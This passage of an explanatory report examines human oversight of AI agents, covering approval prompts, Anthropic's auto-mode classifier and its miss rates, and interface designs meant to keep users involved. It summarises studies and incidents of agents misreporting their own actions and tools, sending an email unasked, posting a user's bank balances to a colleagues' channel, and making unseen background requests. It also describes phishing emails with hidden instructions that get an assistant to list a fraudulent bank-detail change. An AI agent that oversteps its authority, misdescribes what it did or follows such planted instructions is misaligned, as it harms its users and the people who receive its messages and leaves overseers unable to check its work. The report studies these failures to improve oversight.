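None of these records shows how often the agent was wrong, so they cannot show whether users' trust was calibrated to its reliability. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) explains that researchers usually test calibration by varying a system's reliability and measuring how much people rely on it.

Asking people how much they trust a system is a poor substitute. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and point out that people may trust a system highly just because it agrees with them. The share of its suggestions they accept is no better, since it mixes good suggestions with bad ones. Researchers therefore measure two kinds of error, which for an approval prompt would be:

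over-reliance = wrong actions allowed / all wrong actions

under-reliance = right actions refused / all right actions

In the example with a million prompts, users approve 864 of the 1,000 unsafe actions, so over-reliance is 86.4 per cent. Under-reliance is about 3 per cent, since they refuse 29,864 of the 999,000 safe actions.

These measures cannot show whether a user recognised a good action or just went along with it. In many experiments, researchers therefore ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. Relative AI reliance is how often people who were wrong switch to the AI's correct answer, and relative self-reliance is how often people who were right stick to their answer when the AI is wrong. Approval prompts don't collect a first answer, so if Ruth approves the 14th, researchers cannot tell whether she would have chosen it herself.

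To decide between better-targeted supervision and complacency, a company could plant harmless mistakes in the agent's work, with users' consent, and see who stops them. It could also make the agent temporarily less reliable at one kind of task. The two readings predict different results:

| What to measure | Better-targeted supervision | Complacency |
|---|---|---|
| Share of serious mistakes stopped | Steady or rising with experience | Falling with experience |
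| Timing of interruptions | Often before an important action | Mostly after visible trouble |
| Response when the agent gets worse at one task | Closer checking of that task | Little change until something goes wrong |

The company would have to compare users doing similar work, since experienced users may attempt harder tasks. It would also have to include different kinds of mistakes, because someone who is very good at noticing when an agent has misunderstood the request may still allow a dangerous command.

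### Software that approves software

On 14 August 2026, without waiting for such an experiment, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In auto mode, an AI classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user and blocks those it classes as risky. The agent then tries another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions again. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week, for new sessions on the same plans.

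The classifier did far better than people in Anthropic's experiment. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands (89 per cent), and the testers refused only six of those it allowed. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. This comparison is weaker because users could choose their mode and may have used the two for different work, and because an AI model judged the harm.

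All of this evidence concerns coding, as Anthropic states, so it only weakly supports the extension to other apps. A false promise in an email can look ordinary, unlike many dangerous commands. In the version that Anthropic's engineers described, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the material the agent has read. In Ruth's case, it would have received an instruction to handle scheduling emails and then a polite email about scheduling, with nothing to indicate that the trainer was unavailable.

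The classifier also has to work out what the user has authorised. Under its instructions, anything the agent chose to do on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so a request to tidy up does not permit a mass deletion. Anthropic tested that version on 52 real actions in which an agent had done more than the user authorised, and the classifier let 17 per cent through. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. The engineers write that auto mode does not replace careful human review when the stakes are high.

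When software approves the actions, the user only gives the instruction, chooses the settings and can interrupt. Users who used to click "allow" without reading may not feel they have lost much. Yan's participants reported a high level of control whether they approved every action or left some to the AI reviewer. But Didion's participants mostly disowned movements that followed a general command, and a general command may now be all a user contributes.

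Regardless of how anyone felt, the approval click also recorded that a person had the chance to stop the action and chose to allow it. But it could also expose that person to blame for a failure they had little control over, which Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". In auto mode, Ruth could truthfully tell Daniel that she never approved the email. Whether she had authorised it would depend on what the instruction "handle scheduling emails" covered, which nobody had settled in advance.

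## What deployed agents have done in their users' names

Ruth's email is an invented example, and researchers planted the errors in most of the experiments on oversight. Users of deployed agents have described thousands of real failures. They complain mostly about agents that departed from instructions, wasted time and money, or overstepped their authority. They seldom complain about confusion over who acted, but people who don't know that an agent acted are unlikely to complain about it.

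### What users complain about

For *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 on eight Reddit forums about AI. They looked for "delegation failures", in which an agent handles a task in a way its user did not expect. Inability alone does not count, so an agent that cannot fix a bug has not failed in this sense unless it falsely reports having fixed it.

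The researchers sorted 120 such posts into types of failure, then used a language model to search for types they had missed. They ended up with 23 types in seven groups. They then used the model as a classifier, which found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. On 95 posts that two of the researchers had also labelled, an average of 95 per cent of the classifier's labels were right, but it found only 66 per cent of the failures.

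| What the agent did | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Ran on without progress, wasted resources or stopped too early | 29.0% |
| Departed from instructions or from the expected plan | 26.8% |
| Misdescribed its actions, tools, surroundings or sources | 17.3% |
| Overstepped its authority, or asked when it had no need to | 15.7% |
| Flattered the user, gave way too easily or was overconfident | 6.8% |
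| Exposed private information | 2.5% |
| Passed a check without achieving its purpose | 1.9% |

None of the 23 types involves confusion about whether the user or the agent acted. This is weak evidence that such confusion is rare, because most of the posts came from forums where people discuss coding or running their own models, and a programmer who has just set an agent to work usually knows who changed the code. The posts also come from users, not from people like Daniel, who wouldn't know to post about an agent's email because he thinks Ruth wrote it.

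However, two types of report come close. In 679 reports, agents claimed to have done things they hadn't, and in 204, agents misdescribed their own tools. One user's agent said it couldn't email anyone, although it was connected to Gmail. A user who believed this would naturally assume that they had written every message in their sent mail.

Mittal and colleagues also recruited 73 experienced users of agents, who read scenarios for five types of failure. For each type, participants said whether it had happened to them and rated how serious it was and how easy it was to notice. They tended to rate the more serious types as harder to notice (rank correlation −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing). The ratings are opinions about written scenarios, and participants may have considered some failures more serious partly because they seemed hard to notice. If real failures do follow this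 pattern, users would have more trouble catching the serious ones.

People who had experienced a type of failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who had not experienced it but thought it plausible. They were also more willing to keep delegating. They may have learned how to deal with the failure. But people can only report failures they noticed, and because the study covered frequent users, it may have missed people who stopped delegating after an agent badly harmed them.

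### An email the students had asked for

In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), twenty computer science undergraduates used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, for five tasks: finding a payment deadline, drafting and sending an email to a professor, comparing internships, planning two days of work, and checking that an assignment was ready to submit. The students knew that the documents were fictional and that the email went to a test account.

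OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to them first. After each task, the students gave ratings from 1 to 5:

| Average rating | Email | Other four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent succeeded | 3.70 | 4.30 to 4.80 |
| Trust in the agent | 3.10 | 3.80 to 3.95 |
| Wanted it to ask before acting | 4.65 | 2.40 to 2.85 |

All 20 students said the lack of a confirmation step was the riskiest part of the email task, and 18 wanted a preview, though most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that the students minded unauthorised action more than imperfect output. They call it "delegation regret" when users regret an action because they would not have authorised it, even if the agent did it well.

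The students' task included having the email sent, but sending it was arguably still unauthorised because they seem to have agreed to it on the assumption that they would see the email first. One student acknowledged having told OpenClaw to send the email but still thought it should have waited for someone to review it, in case there was something to add or leave out. Ruth could say much the same about her instruction to handle scheduling emails.

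The comparison with output quality is also somewhat unclear, because the email received the lowest success rating of the five tasks and some of the students' discomfort may have been about what it said. The researchers asked for the most confusing or risky aspect of each task, so the students' unanimous answer shows what they thought was risky but not how much it bothered them.

Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people want to be asked when an action is irreversible and visible to others, more than when the stakes are high. The students' wish to approve the agent's action was weakest for the assignment check, although it had the highest stakes. But in that task the agent only identified the right file and left the submission to the students. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate these influences. All the students did the tasks in the same order, and another agent might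 have shown them the email before sending it.

Nobody in this study doubted who had sent the email, and the researchers did not ask whether the students felt it was their own. The students cared about a message they hadn't written, which is weak evidence against the idea that delegation makes people indifferent to what goes out in their name. But if they had been given the chance to check the email, they might not have checked it well, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown.

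### Bank balances in the wrong channel

The best-documented recent incident concerns Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company. *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026), a consultancy's blog post, summarises the account Mac gave to Business Insider. Mac had set up a personal "CFO" agent, with read-only access to his bank accounts, to report on them every month. He wanted nobody else to see the report, which the agent was supposed to post in "My Personal Exec Team", a chat he had created for himself and his agents.

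On its first monthly run, the agent posted the report to the "Exec-team" channel of Mac's company Slack, where his colleagues could see his balance, savings and biggest expenses. Mac seems to have learned of it from his head of product, who messaged him to say he thought Mac had meant to post the company's bank balance. So at least one colleague believed Mac had posted the report himself. Mac wrote that the agent had posted the balances "As me" (Tangermann, 2026, *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank*).

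Mac's instruction was much clearer than Ruth's, and it named the right place. But he had connected his work Slack to one of his agents, and all his agents shared the same connections. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, reports that they also shared one cloud computer. The read-only setting kept the agent from moving Mac's money but did not limit where it could post what it read. Afterwards Mac disconnected his agents from everything, including his calendars and bank accounts.

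His colleague's mistake about who wrote the post did no obvious harm. It may even have helped, since people have good reason to tell a colleague who seems to have made an embarrassing slip. A label on the post naming the agent would not have hidden the balances.

### An alleged email to the FBI

Another story reached a much larger audience on far weaker evidence. In September 2026, a Reddit user alleged that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from their connected Gmail account without being asked. A post on X with screenshots of the discussion drew more than 8.2 million views, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Emailed FBI From Connected Gmail, Vows 'No More' Unauthorised Actions* (2026). The article found no independent evidence that the email was sent or received.

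The screenshots appear to show ChatGPT describing what it had done in the account. That is poor evidence, because one of the most common failures in Mittal's collection is an agent claiming to have done something it hadn't. The user may have been wrong about the email because ChatGPT was wrong about it. A copy in the account's sent mail, or confirmation from the FBI, would be much better evidence.

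If the email did go out, it came from an account the user had connected, but the user says they had not asked for any message. The FBI would have had little reason to think that anyone but the account's owner had written it. The agent would then have acted without permission, as in the case of the email that Katie Jacobs Stanton's assistant sent without consulting her, but the FBI might take such a message much more seriously than the recipient of that email.

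### Requests while nobody was there

Heaton also describes an investigation by NewCore, which sells a system for controlling what AI agents can access. NewCore had given its staff Grok Bot, the assistant in Mac's case. Over five days, two bots on employees' accounts made 31 requests to read calendars, email, Slack and other work tools while nobody was talking to them. Some requests came while the employee's laptop was shut.

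One bot kept making requests even though its owner had refused a morning check-in four times. None of the 31 requests appeared in the chat history. The bots got no data, but only because NewCore's system held each request until the employee approved it, and no employee did. Grok Bot's developer told NewCore that these background check-ins were a built-in feature. They are on by default, though an administrator can now turn them off.

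NewCore profits when companies worry about agents, and two bots are a very small sample. Even so, the case shows how an agent can use a person's account without giving that person any reason to check. An employee who relied on the chat history would have concluded the bot had done nothing. The bots only tried to read, but the same connections can also let an agent send email and change calendar entries.

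### Whether it mattered who seemed to act

In all these cases, an agent acted through someone else's account or on their behalf, but that alone does not make them failures of authorship. One way to tell is to ask what would have changed if everyone had known an agent was acting.

| Case | What went wrong | If everyone had known |
|---|---|---|
| The students' email | The agent sent it without a final review | They did know, and still objected |
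| Mac's bank balances | Shared connections and the wrong channel | His colleagues would still have seen them |
| The alleged FBI email | The agent sent it unasked, if it sent it | The email would still have gone out, but the FBI might have read it differently |
| Grok Bot's requests | A background feature that left no trace in the chat | The employees could have disconnected their accounts |
| Ruth's invented email | The agent made a promise it had not checked | Daniel might have asked Ruth before relying on it |

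The last two rows are the only cases where knowing who acted would clearly have given someone a chance to prevent harm. In Mac's case, separate connections for his work and personal agents would have been more useful than any label. The students wanted to see the email, and a note saying that OpenClaw had sent it would not have satisfied them.

Recipients can also sometimes tell an agent from its user. Banks have detected personal AI agents operating in customers' accounts, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. But a bank has the means and motive to look for unusual activity, while Daniel can judge only from a polite email signed with Ruth's name.

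Mistaken authorship could do more harm when the text comes from a third party. Heaton describes phishing emails containing instructions that people can't see but an AI assistant can read. In one example, the hidden instruction was for an email-summarising assistant to list changing a supplier's bank details as an urgent task. A user who found this on their to-do list would probably think the assistant had taken it from genuine correspondence. Knowing where the task came from would be enough to stop the fraud, but a user who felt like the author of the list might be more likely to act on it.

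None of this tests whether a weak sense of authorship causes weak oversight. If it does, users who don't feel that an agent's work is theirs should miss errors they could have caught, so a case is informative only if the user had a chance to catch one. Mac had no such chance when the agent posted his balances. His chance came earlier, when he connected his work Slack, but nobody knows whether he would have checked the settings more carefully if his agents' posts had felt like his own.

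The employee who refused the check-ins four times was paying attention, so indifference cannot explain why the bot kept making requests. The alleged email to the FBI can't count for or against the hypothesis until someone confirms that it exists. These incidents do support the simpler explanation that people cannot oversee actions they don't see. An incident would be more useful if a user like Ruth had first said how much the agent's emails felt like her own, then read the false promise in its reply and let it stand.

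### What incident reports leave out

Reports like these cannot show how often agents fail. Although 2.7 per cent of the posts in Mittal's collection described a delegation failure, this is not a failure rate, because one post may describe a single task, a month of work or no task at all. The number of reports also depends on what people notice and what they bother to write about:

reports = failures × share noticed × share of noticed failures that people report

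Suppose, using invented numbers, that agents get stuck in 1,000 endless loops and make 5,000 false promises by email. Users notice 90 per cent of the loops but only 5 per cent of the promises, and they write a post about one in 50 of the failures they notice. They would publish 18 posts about loops and five about promises, although the promises were five times as common.

Reddit posts seem to be a poor measure of how many users have experienced each type of agent failure. Excessive flattery made up 1.3 per cent of the failures in the posts, but 13 of the 16 users who rated it had experienced it. Agents continuing to run without making progress made up 15.4 per cent, and 11 of 17 users had experienced that. Across all 23 types, the ranking on Reddit had almost no correlation (0.03) with how many users had experienced each one. Mittal and colleagues therefore use the posts to identify kinds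 of failure, not to estimate how common they are.

Their survey gives only a rough idea of that too, since between 14 and 17 people rated each type. Only one of 14 people had experienced an exposure of private information, but with so small a sample the true share among similar users could be as high as a third. An agent can also expose information without its user finding out. More people had experienced the types that were rated easier to notice, as we would expect if some of the others had gone unnoticed.

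Incident reports also give little evidence of what users felt before anything went wrong. Mac wrote that the incident had scared him, but he wrote this after his colleagues had seen his finances. His post does not show whether he had seen the agent as an extension of himself, an assistant or software he seldom thought about. By then he also had a good reason to make clear that an agent was responsible, so the post is better evidence of the authorship he claimed than of what he had felt.

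Users' memory is another problem. Before showing the 73 users any scenarios, Mittal and colleagues asked them to recall a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 described a specific delegation failure. Their answers covered 14 of the 23 types, and none mentioned flattery. If people forget many of the failures, they are unlikely to remember accurately how much the work felt like theirs before the failure.

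The public record leaves out cases that nobody noticed, and this gap is especially serious for authorship. If the trainer had been free on the 14th, Daniel would have thanked Ruth, the course would have gone ahead, and nobody would have learned that she had neither written nor read the email. An agent can pass for its user many times without anyone complaining, and the cases that become public are mostly those in which something else also went wrong, such as a post in the wrong channel.

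NewCore avoided part of this problem because its system recorded the bots' requests whether or not anyone noticed them. A company could do something similar on a larger scale to estimate how often agents mislead people about who is acting. With the consent of the people involved, it could randomly sample messages that agents had sent, ask users whether they knew about each one, and ask recipients who they thought had written it. It would have to ask soon after the messages were sent, before people forgot.

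## Interface designs meant to keep users involved

Designers can involve users in an agent's work without asking them to approve every action. They can encourage users to give fuller instructions, show what the agent is about to do, or mark afterwards which parts of a text an AI wrote. Some of these designs make people feel more like the author of the result, but that doesn't necessarily help them find its errors. If Ruth came to feel that her agent's emails were her own but still missed the false promise about the trainer, she would have an illusion of control, feeling more in control than she was.

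### Before the agent starts

A specific instruction can make people more willing to say that they caused the result, as it did in the game by Didion and colleagues. But that game contained no errors, so it didn't test whether people would catch them.

Joshi and Vogel (2026), in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, tried to get people to write more when they asked an AI for a short story. In an experiment published in 2025, they had fixed the length of people's prompts at between 3 and 150 words, and people felt more ownership of stories that came from longer prompts. But users dislike strict minimums, so this time the researchers made short prompts tiresome to submit. In one version, people had to hold down the submit button. In another, they had to move a slider up and down. The cost fell as the prompt grew:

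cost = maximum cost × (1 − words / 150)

Users had to hold the button for up to 60 seconds or move the slider up to 225 times before submitting, and the requirement shrank as they wrote more. Someone who wrote 15 words had to hold the button for 54 seconds or move the slider 203 times. Someone who wrote 150 words could submit immediately.

Among the 29 people in the analysis, the median prompt had 15 words with an ordinary button, 35 with the holding button and 49 with the slider. The median score for ownership of the story was 28 out of 100 with the ordinary button, 41 with the holding button and 47.5 with the slider. But participants always used the ordinary button first, so practice or growing interest in the task may explain part of the rise.

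Many participants accepted the extra effort rather than write more to avoid it. Of the 29 who had the holding button, 15 added no words after first trying to submit and just held it down. One participant said the slider created a "slightly deeper connection since I sort of had to work for it", although moving a slider adds nothing to a story. Feelings of ownership also correlated more strongly with mental demand (0.50) than with the number of words (0.28). People may therefore feel that something is theirs because they worked for it, even if the work gave them no influence over it.

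In a second experiment with 30 people, an AI also suggested questions to consider, such as how the characters' relationship affected the story. The median prompt length grew to more than 150 words with the button and the slider, but ownership was not significantly higher than in the first experiment. Joshi and Vogel suggest that ownership may level off as prompts get longer, or that the AI's questions influenced what people thought about and made the story feel less like theirs.

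Neither experiment measured whether people noticed errors. A longer instruction would have helped Ruth if it had told the agent not to speak for trainers, but she could also have met a length requirement with 150 words about her preferred tone, which would not have helped.

**Who starts the work** may also matter, especially now that some agents act without a new request. Sarraf and Iden (2026), in *Agency Over Time*, predict that people will feel more agency when they start an interaction than when the AI does, and that being able to steer the AI will reduce this difference. They plan to test this over four weeks with a writing assistant for a business consulting task, but have published no results yet.

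The study measures both how much people appreciate the AI's output and how much agency they feel. Even if both rise, oversight may not improve, because users who think more highly of an assistant's suggestions could have less reason to check them.

**Shared planning** lets users read and edit an agent's plan before the agent starts work. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans, which is promising but does not show that they trust the agent to the right degree. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites research by He and colleagues in which involving users in planning did not support appropriate trust. Wheeler and colleagues describe a study in which 248 people used an agent for tasks such as booking flights and making payments. The quality of the plan and users' involvement in carrying it out affected how much they trusted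 the agent, how well that trust matched its reliability, and how well they and the agent performed together.

A sensible plan can still go wrong when the agent carries it out. Ruth might approve "check the calendar, then answer Daniel" because nothing in it mentions the trainer. For important or vaguely specified tasks, Mittal and colleagues propose an interactive "dry run" that would preview the whole job and let the user correct it. If the dry run included the wording of the reply, Ruth would at least see the false promise. Pochampally and colleagues, whose students wanted to see their email before the agent sent it, call for experiments with action previews and different levels of confirmation.

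### While the agent works

An agent can also announce its next step. In *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, Le Goff, Rey and colleagues tested this in two experiments where people supervised a simulated aircraft task. Messages about what the system would do next made people more willing to accept its behaviour and improved their performance.

Announcing what an agent is about to do might make people feel more as if they had caused the action, as the instructions did in Wegner's mirror experiment. The announcement also gives them useful information. For example, a supervisor who knows that an aircraft is about to turn can check whether the turn is safe. If announcements improve performance, the improvement may therefore come from the information rather than from a stronger feeling of control. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving everyone the same information,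 but giving it to some people immediately before the action and to others much earlier.

*Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions* reports an experiment in which additional information about a system's decision was associated with a stronger sense of agency, more confidence and better performance. It is unclear whether people performed better because they felt more agency, or felt more agency because the information helped them perform well.

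*Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency* (Nakashima and Kumada, 2022) reports that a brief flash raised people's feeling of control, even though it gave them no useful information. The 24 participants watched a black circle cross a screen and pressed a key to brake it near a goal. In 90 of every 105 trials, the computer stopped the circle whatever they did. Participants knew this would often happen, but not in which trials. In half of the automatic trials in one block, the circle flashed white when they pressed the key.

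Participants rated from 0 to 10 to what extent they had stopped the circle themselves. In the automatic trials, the average was 5.82 without the flash and 6.08 with it. A flash at a random moment lowered the ratings, so the flash did not work just by attracting attention. In a second experiment, with 24 other people, the flash raised the average from 5.07 to 5.51. A white square that appeared above the circle had no significant effect.

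These increases are small, but so was the drop that automation caused. When the key actually stopped the circle, average ratings were 6.80 in the first experiment and 6.47 in the second. The flash restored roughly a quarter to a third of the lost feeling of control, although the key press controlled only the flash. In a third experiment, where participants knew they always controlled the circle, the flash made no difference.

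Nakashima and Kumada also report that the flash helped people more if their ratings had fallen further under automation (correlation 0.43). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they calculated both the fall and the recovery using the same ratings from trials without the flash. Someone who gave unusually low ratings in those trials by chance would show both a larger fall and a larger recovery.

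An agent's interface could do something similar. Ruth might move a slider marked "careful" and see the agent's icon pulse in response, even if the setting barely changed what the agent did. Nakashima and Kumada warn that a false sense of control could make people careless and cause accidents, and that designers who create one may be deceiving users. But they did not test whether it makes people careless. Pagliari and colleagues write that illusions of control are common when people work with automated systems, and that designers must weigh the ethical problems of inducing them against the benefit of keeping operators engaged. That benefit is uncertain, since a user can enjoy feeling in control without paying more attention.

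### Writing in the user's style

Many writing assistants give users control over each sentence, yet the text still feels less like their own. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, asked 176 people to write an email without AI, a project proposal with AI suggestions and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", an AI presented as a writing coach. Suggestions appeared only when participants asked for them, were at most one sentence long, and stayed grey until accepted. Half of the participants also provided a sample of their writing, which the AI used to imitate their style.

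| Change | Effect on ownership (7-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Proposal with AI suggestions, compared with the unaided email | −1.03 |
| Cover letter with "Emma", compared with the unaided email | −0.85 |
| Suggestions in the writer's own style | +0.43 |

Personalisation made up for about half of the loss of ownership in the cover letter. But participants always wrote the email alone and the other two texts with AI, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of AI from the effect of writing a different kind of text. The experiment also cannot show whether short suggestions, or letting writers ask for them, protected ownership, because both AI tasks had these same features.

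*Vibe Interventions* (Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit with a different product. An AI built apps to help 240 people walk more, eat better or spend less time on their phones, and another 60 people received a standard app. All participants answered questions about their interests and motivations, but the AI saw the answers only when it built personalised apps. The average sense of ownership was 3.49 out of 5 for apps that were personalised and 2.88 for apps that were not, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. The researchers treat this comparison as exploratory and did not correct for the many other comparisons they made.

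In a study by Ahmed and colleagues, letting people revise their app had no detectable effect on how much ownership they felt. Average ownership was 3.16 when revision was combined with personalisation, lower than with personalisation alone. Each revision rebuilt the whole app and could discard parts that people liked, so an editor that kept those parts might have produced a different result. People who made more revisions felt less ownership, but they probably revised more because the first version suited them badly.

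These results seem to conflict with the first ghostwriter study by Draxler and colleagues, in which people felt no more ownership of postcards in their own style than of generic ones. But that study had only 15 people in each group. If personalisation raised ownership by 0.42 standard deviations, a simple comparison of groups that size would detect it only about one time in five, so the study may have missed a real effect.

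People's beliefs about personalisation may also have mattered, since Draxler and colleagues told both groups that the postcards were personalised. In Zhang and colleagues' study, only the personalised group had supplied a writing sample, so knowing that the AI had used it may have caused some of the increase. This explanation fits Ahmed and colleagues' apps less well, because everyone had answered the same questions and people had to recognise themselves in the result.

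None of these studies measured how well people found errors, and personalisation may make errors harder to find. Writers who received suggestions in their own style used about five percentage points more AI text, but did not edit significantly more. Without personalisation, suggestions sometimes sounded more confident than the rest of the letter, which Zhang and colleagues thought made them seem out of place. Ruth would not get that warning from text in her own style, and this is the danger the proxy agency hypothesis describes.

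### Showing what the AI did

Users can check a text more selectively if they know which parts came from an AI. HaLLMark, a writing tool by Hoque and colleagues, shows where text came from in an interactive visualisation. The editor by Zhang and colleagues shows AI suggestions in grey only until the writer accepts them, when they turn black. Zhang and colleagues propose permanent marks in the margin and a meter showing how much of a draft came from the AI, but did not build either.

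Permanent marks could help with the memory problem that Zindulka and colleagues found, since Ruth would not have to remember a week later who wrote each sentence. It is less clear whether they would help her find a false sentence. Reviewers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written, but the researchers did not count the faults the reviewers found. If an agent wrote the whole email, marking all of it would not show Ruth which sentences to check.

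An agent can also show a record of what it did. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising an agent that browses the web. Users can edit the plan, take over the browser, approve actions that cannot be undone, and see screenshots and a list of every step. In a first study with 12 people, results were still wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect recipes and ten of twelve attempts to compare aquarium prices. One participant believed from the agent's record that it had added three items to a shopping cart, though the cart contained only two.

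Mittal and colleagues suggest giving users evidence from the system itself, such as screenshots or short replays, because agents sometimes misdescribe their own actions. Such evidence would have been better than the agent's account of the cart. But Magentic-UI already had screenshots, so providing evidence is not enough if users have to find the important part themselves.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant evidence. Twelve other people, all employees of a large technology company, each checked eight finished tasks, four with the ordinary record and four with the new interface. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

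| | Ordinary record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing one (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The second row follows from the study's averages. The new interface did not help people catch more wrong answers, and the two extra correct judgements came from accepting right answers they would otherwise have rejected. The time saving is uncertain because its confidence interval includes no difference. The rise in confidence is also uncertain, since it is based on only 11 missed errors with each interface, but it is worrying because people who feel sure have little reason to check again.

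The green ticks beside the requirements may have caused some of this confidence. They were based on the agent's own reasoning, so a tick appeared even when the agent wrongly believed it had met a requirement. One participant accepted results because the plan, requirements and assumptions all made sense. In Ruth's case, a tick beside "trainer available" would have made matters worse. A line saying "assumed that the trainer is available" might have reminded her of the trainer's message, so the list of assumptions seems more useful than the ticks.

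### Making users think first

Some designs, called cognitive forcing functions, interrupt people so that they think before relying on an AI. The interface may make users wait before they see the AI's answer, or commit to their own answer first. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues that Joshi and Vogel describe, a delay before the AI's suggestion encouraged more analytical thinking and reduced over-reliance. The drop in over-reliance is more relevant to oversight than a rise in ownership, because over-reliance means following the AI when one should not. Wheeler and colleagues note that people find such designs less convenient or satisfying.

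A simple prompt to reflect demands less of users. Joshi and Vogel also cite research by Wang and colleagues in which a delay encouraged people to think more before posting on social media. Didion and colleagues recommend deliberate reflection for users who instruct an agent. But a general question such as "Are you sure?" might only have led Ruth to recheck the reply's tone. Most of the programmers who missed silent defects in Dissanayake's experiment had checked something, so users may need help deciding what to check more than encouragement to check.

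Asking users to decide on an answer before they see the agent's draft could help them recall relevant details. Suppose the software asked Ruth, before showing her the draft, "Which date would you offer, and who has to be free?" She would have to think about the trainer, and might remember the message from a week earlier. If she saw the finished reply first, the 14th would already look settled. The question would not help if she had completely forgotten the message, or if she simply typed "the 14th, everyone".

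If an agent answers Daniel while Ruth is in a meeting, she has no chance to commit. This design would require the agent to wait for her, which would make Daniel wait too.

### Which outcomes the evidence covers

The studies in this table measured different things, and few measured both the feeling of authorship and the ability to find errors. A dash means the research described here reported no result for that design.

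| Design | Felt agency or ownership | Finding errors or performance | Trust or reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific instructions | Higher ratings; no change in binding | – | – |
| Costs for short prompts | More ownership | – | – |
| User starts or steers the work | Experiment planned | – | Experiment planned, on appreciation of output |
| Shared planning | – | – | No support for appropriate trust |
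| Announced actions | – | Better performance | More acceptance |
| Flash after a key press | Higher ratings | – | – |
| Personalised output | More ownership in two of three studies | – | More AI text used |
| Marks on AI text | – | More time spent looking | – |
| List of requirements and assumptions | – | No more errors caught | More confidence in missed errors |
| Delay before the AI's answer | – | – | Less over-reliance |

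These studies do not show whether feeling more like an author makes people better or worse at checking an agent's work. There are no error results for the designs that most clearly affected ownership, and the most direct test of error finding did not measure it. False confidence rose with an interface that explained the agent's work, but without a measure of ownership, that rise cannot be attributed to people feeling more like authors.

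An experiment with the flash could help fill this gap by testing whether feeling in control improves oversight. The flash is suited to this because it changes how much control people feel without giving them more control or information. Researchers could let people press a key to start each of an agent's steps, have the interface flash in response for half of them, and plant the same errors in everyone's work. If people who saw the flash caught more errors, feeling in control probably helps oversight. If they caught fewer, or became more confident without catching more, the flash would have created a harmful illusion. The experiment would need many participants, because the flash raised ratings by less than half a point out of 10.

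### The cost of staying involved

Users delegate partly to save time and effort, and most of these designs reduce that saving somewhat. People who had to hold a button or move a slider reported more effort and frustration. In Ahmed and colleagues' experiment, the median session lasted 21 minutes with a personalised app and 32 minutes when people could also revise it, but their sense of ownership was no higher. Zhang and colleagues found that AI suggestions reduced writers' mental workload by about 0.9 points on a 7-point scale. Restoring ownership by making writing hard again would remove much of this benefit.

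The saving from delegation is roughly

time saved = time to do the task − time to instruct, check and correct the agent

Suppose Ruth spends an hour a day answering 20 scheduling emails, three minutes on each. If the agent drafts the replies and she reads each draft for 30 seconds, she saves 50 minutes. If she must first spend two minutes on each email deciding which date to offer and who has to be free, she saves only 10. She might then prefer to write the replies herself, particularly if she also has to correct some of the drafts.

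If the software asked Ruth to think first only when a draft promises something on another person's behalf, three such emails a day would take her six extra minutes, and she would still save 44. The agent could apply this rule without having read the trainer's message, since the words "the trainer can make it" would be enough to trigger the question. But it would have to recognise such promises reliably, and Ruth would have to keep taking the question seriously. If she came to find it tiresome, she might respond as many of Joshi and Vogel's participants did to the button, and put up with the delay without thinking any more about the task.

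## Giving the agent an identity of its own

Interface designs that keep Ruth involved don't change the record, which still lists her as the only sender of an email that her agent wrote and sent. To change the record, the people who run her mail system have to give the agent its own identity. Engineers have had a standard way to do this since 2020. With it, Ruth's company could have worked out who sent the reply to Daniel, though nobody would have learned from it that the trainer was unavailable.

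### Borrowing a login

A mail server checks whether a request comes with something only the account's owner should have, such as a password or the cookie a browser keeps after someone signs in. If Ruth gives her agent her password, or lets it use a browser where she is signed in, the agent's requests come with the same proof as hers. The server's log might then read "ruth, send, 14:07", just as it would if she had sent the reply herself. An administrator could look for indirect signs, such as the network address, but an agent running on Ruth's laptop has the same address she does.

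*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from NIST, the US standards agency, reports that people now commonly give agents their personal and work credentials. It warns that this makes it hard to hold anyone accountable, especially in fields such as finance and health, where nobody should be able to deny a transaction they made. Running an agent under the user's own computer account causes the same problem.

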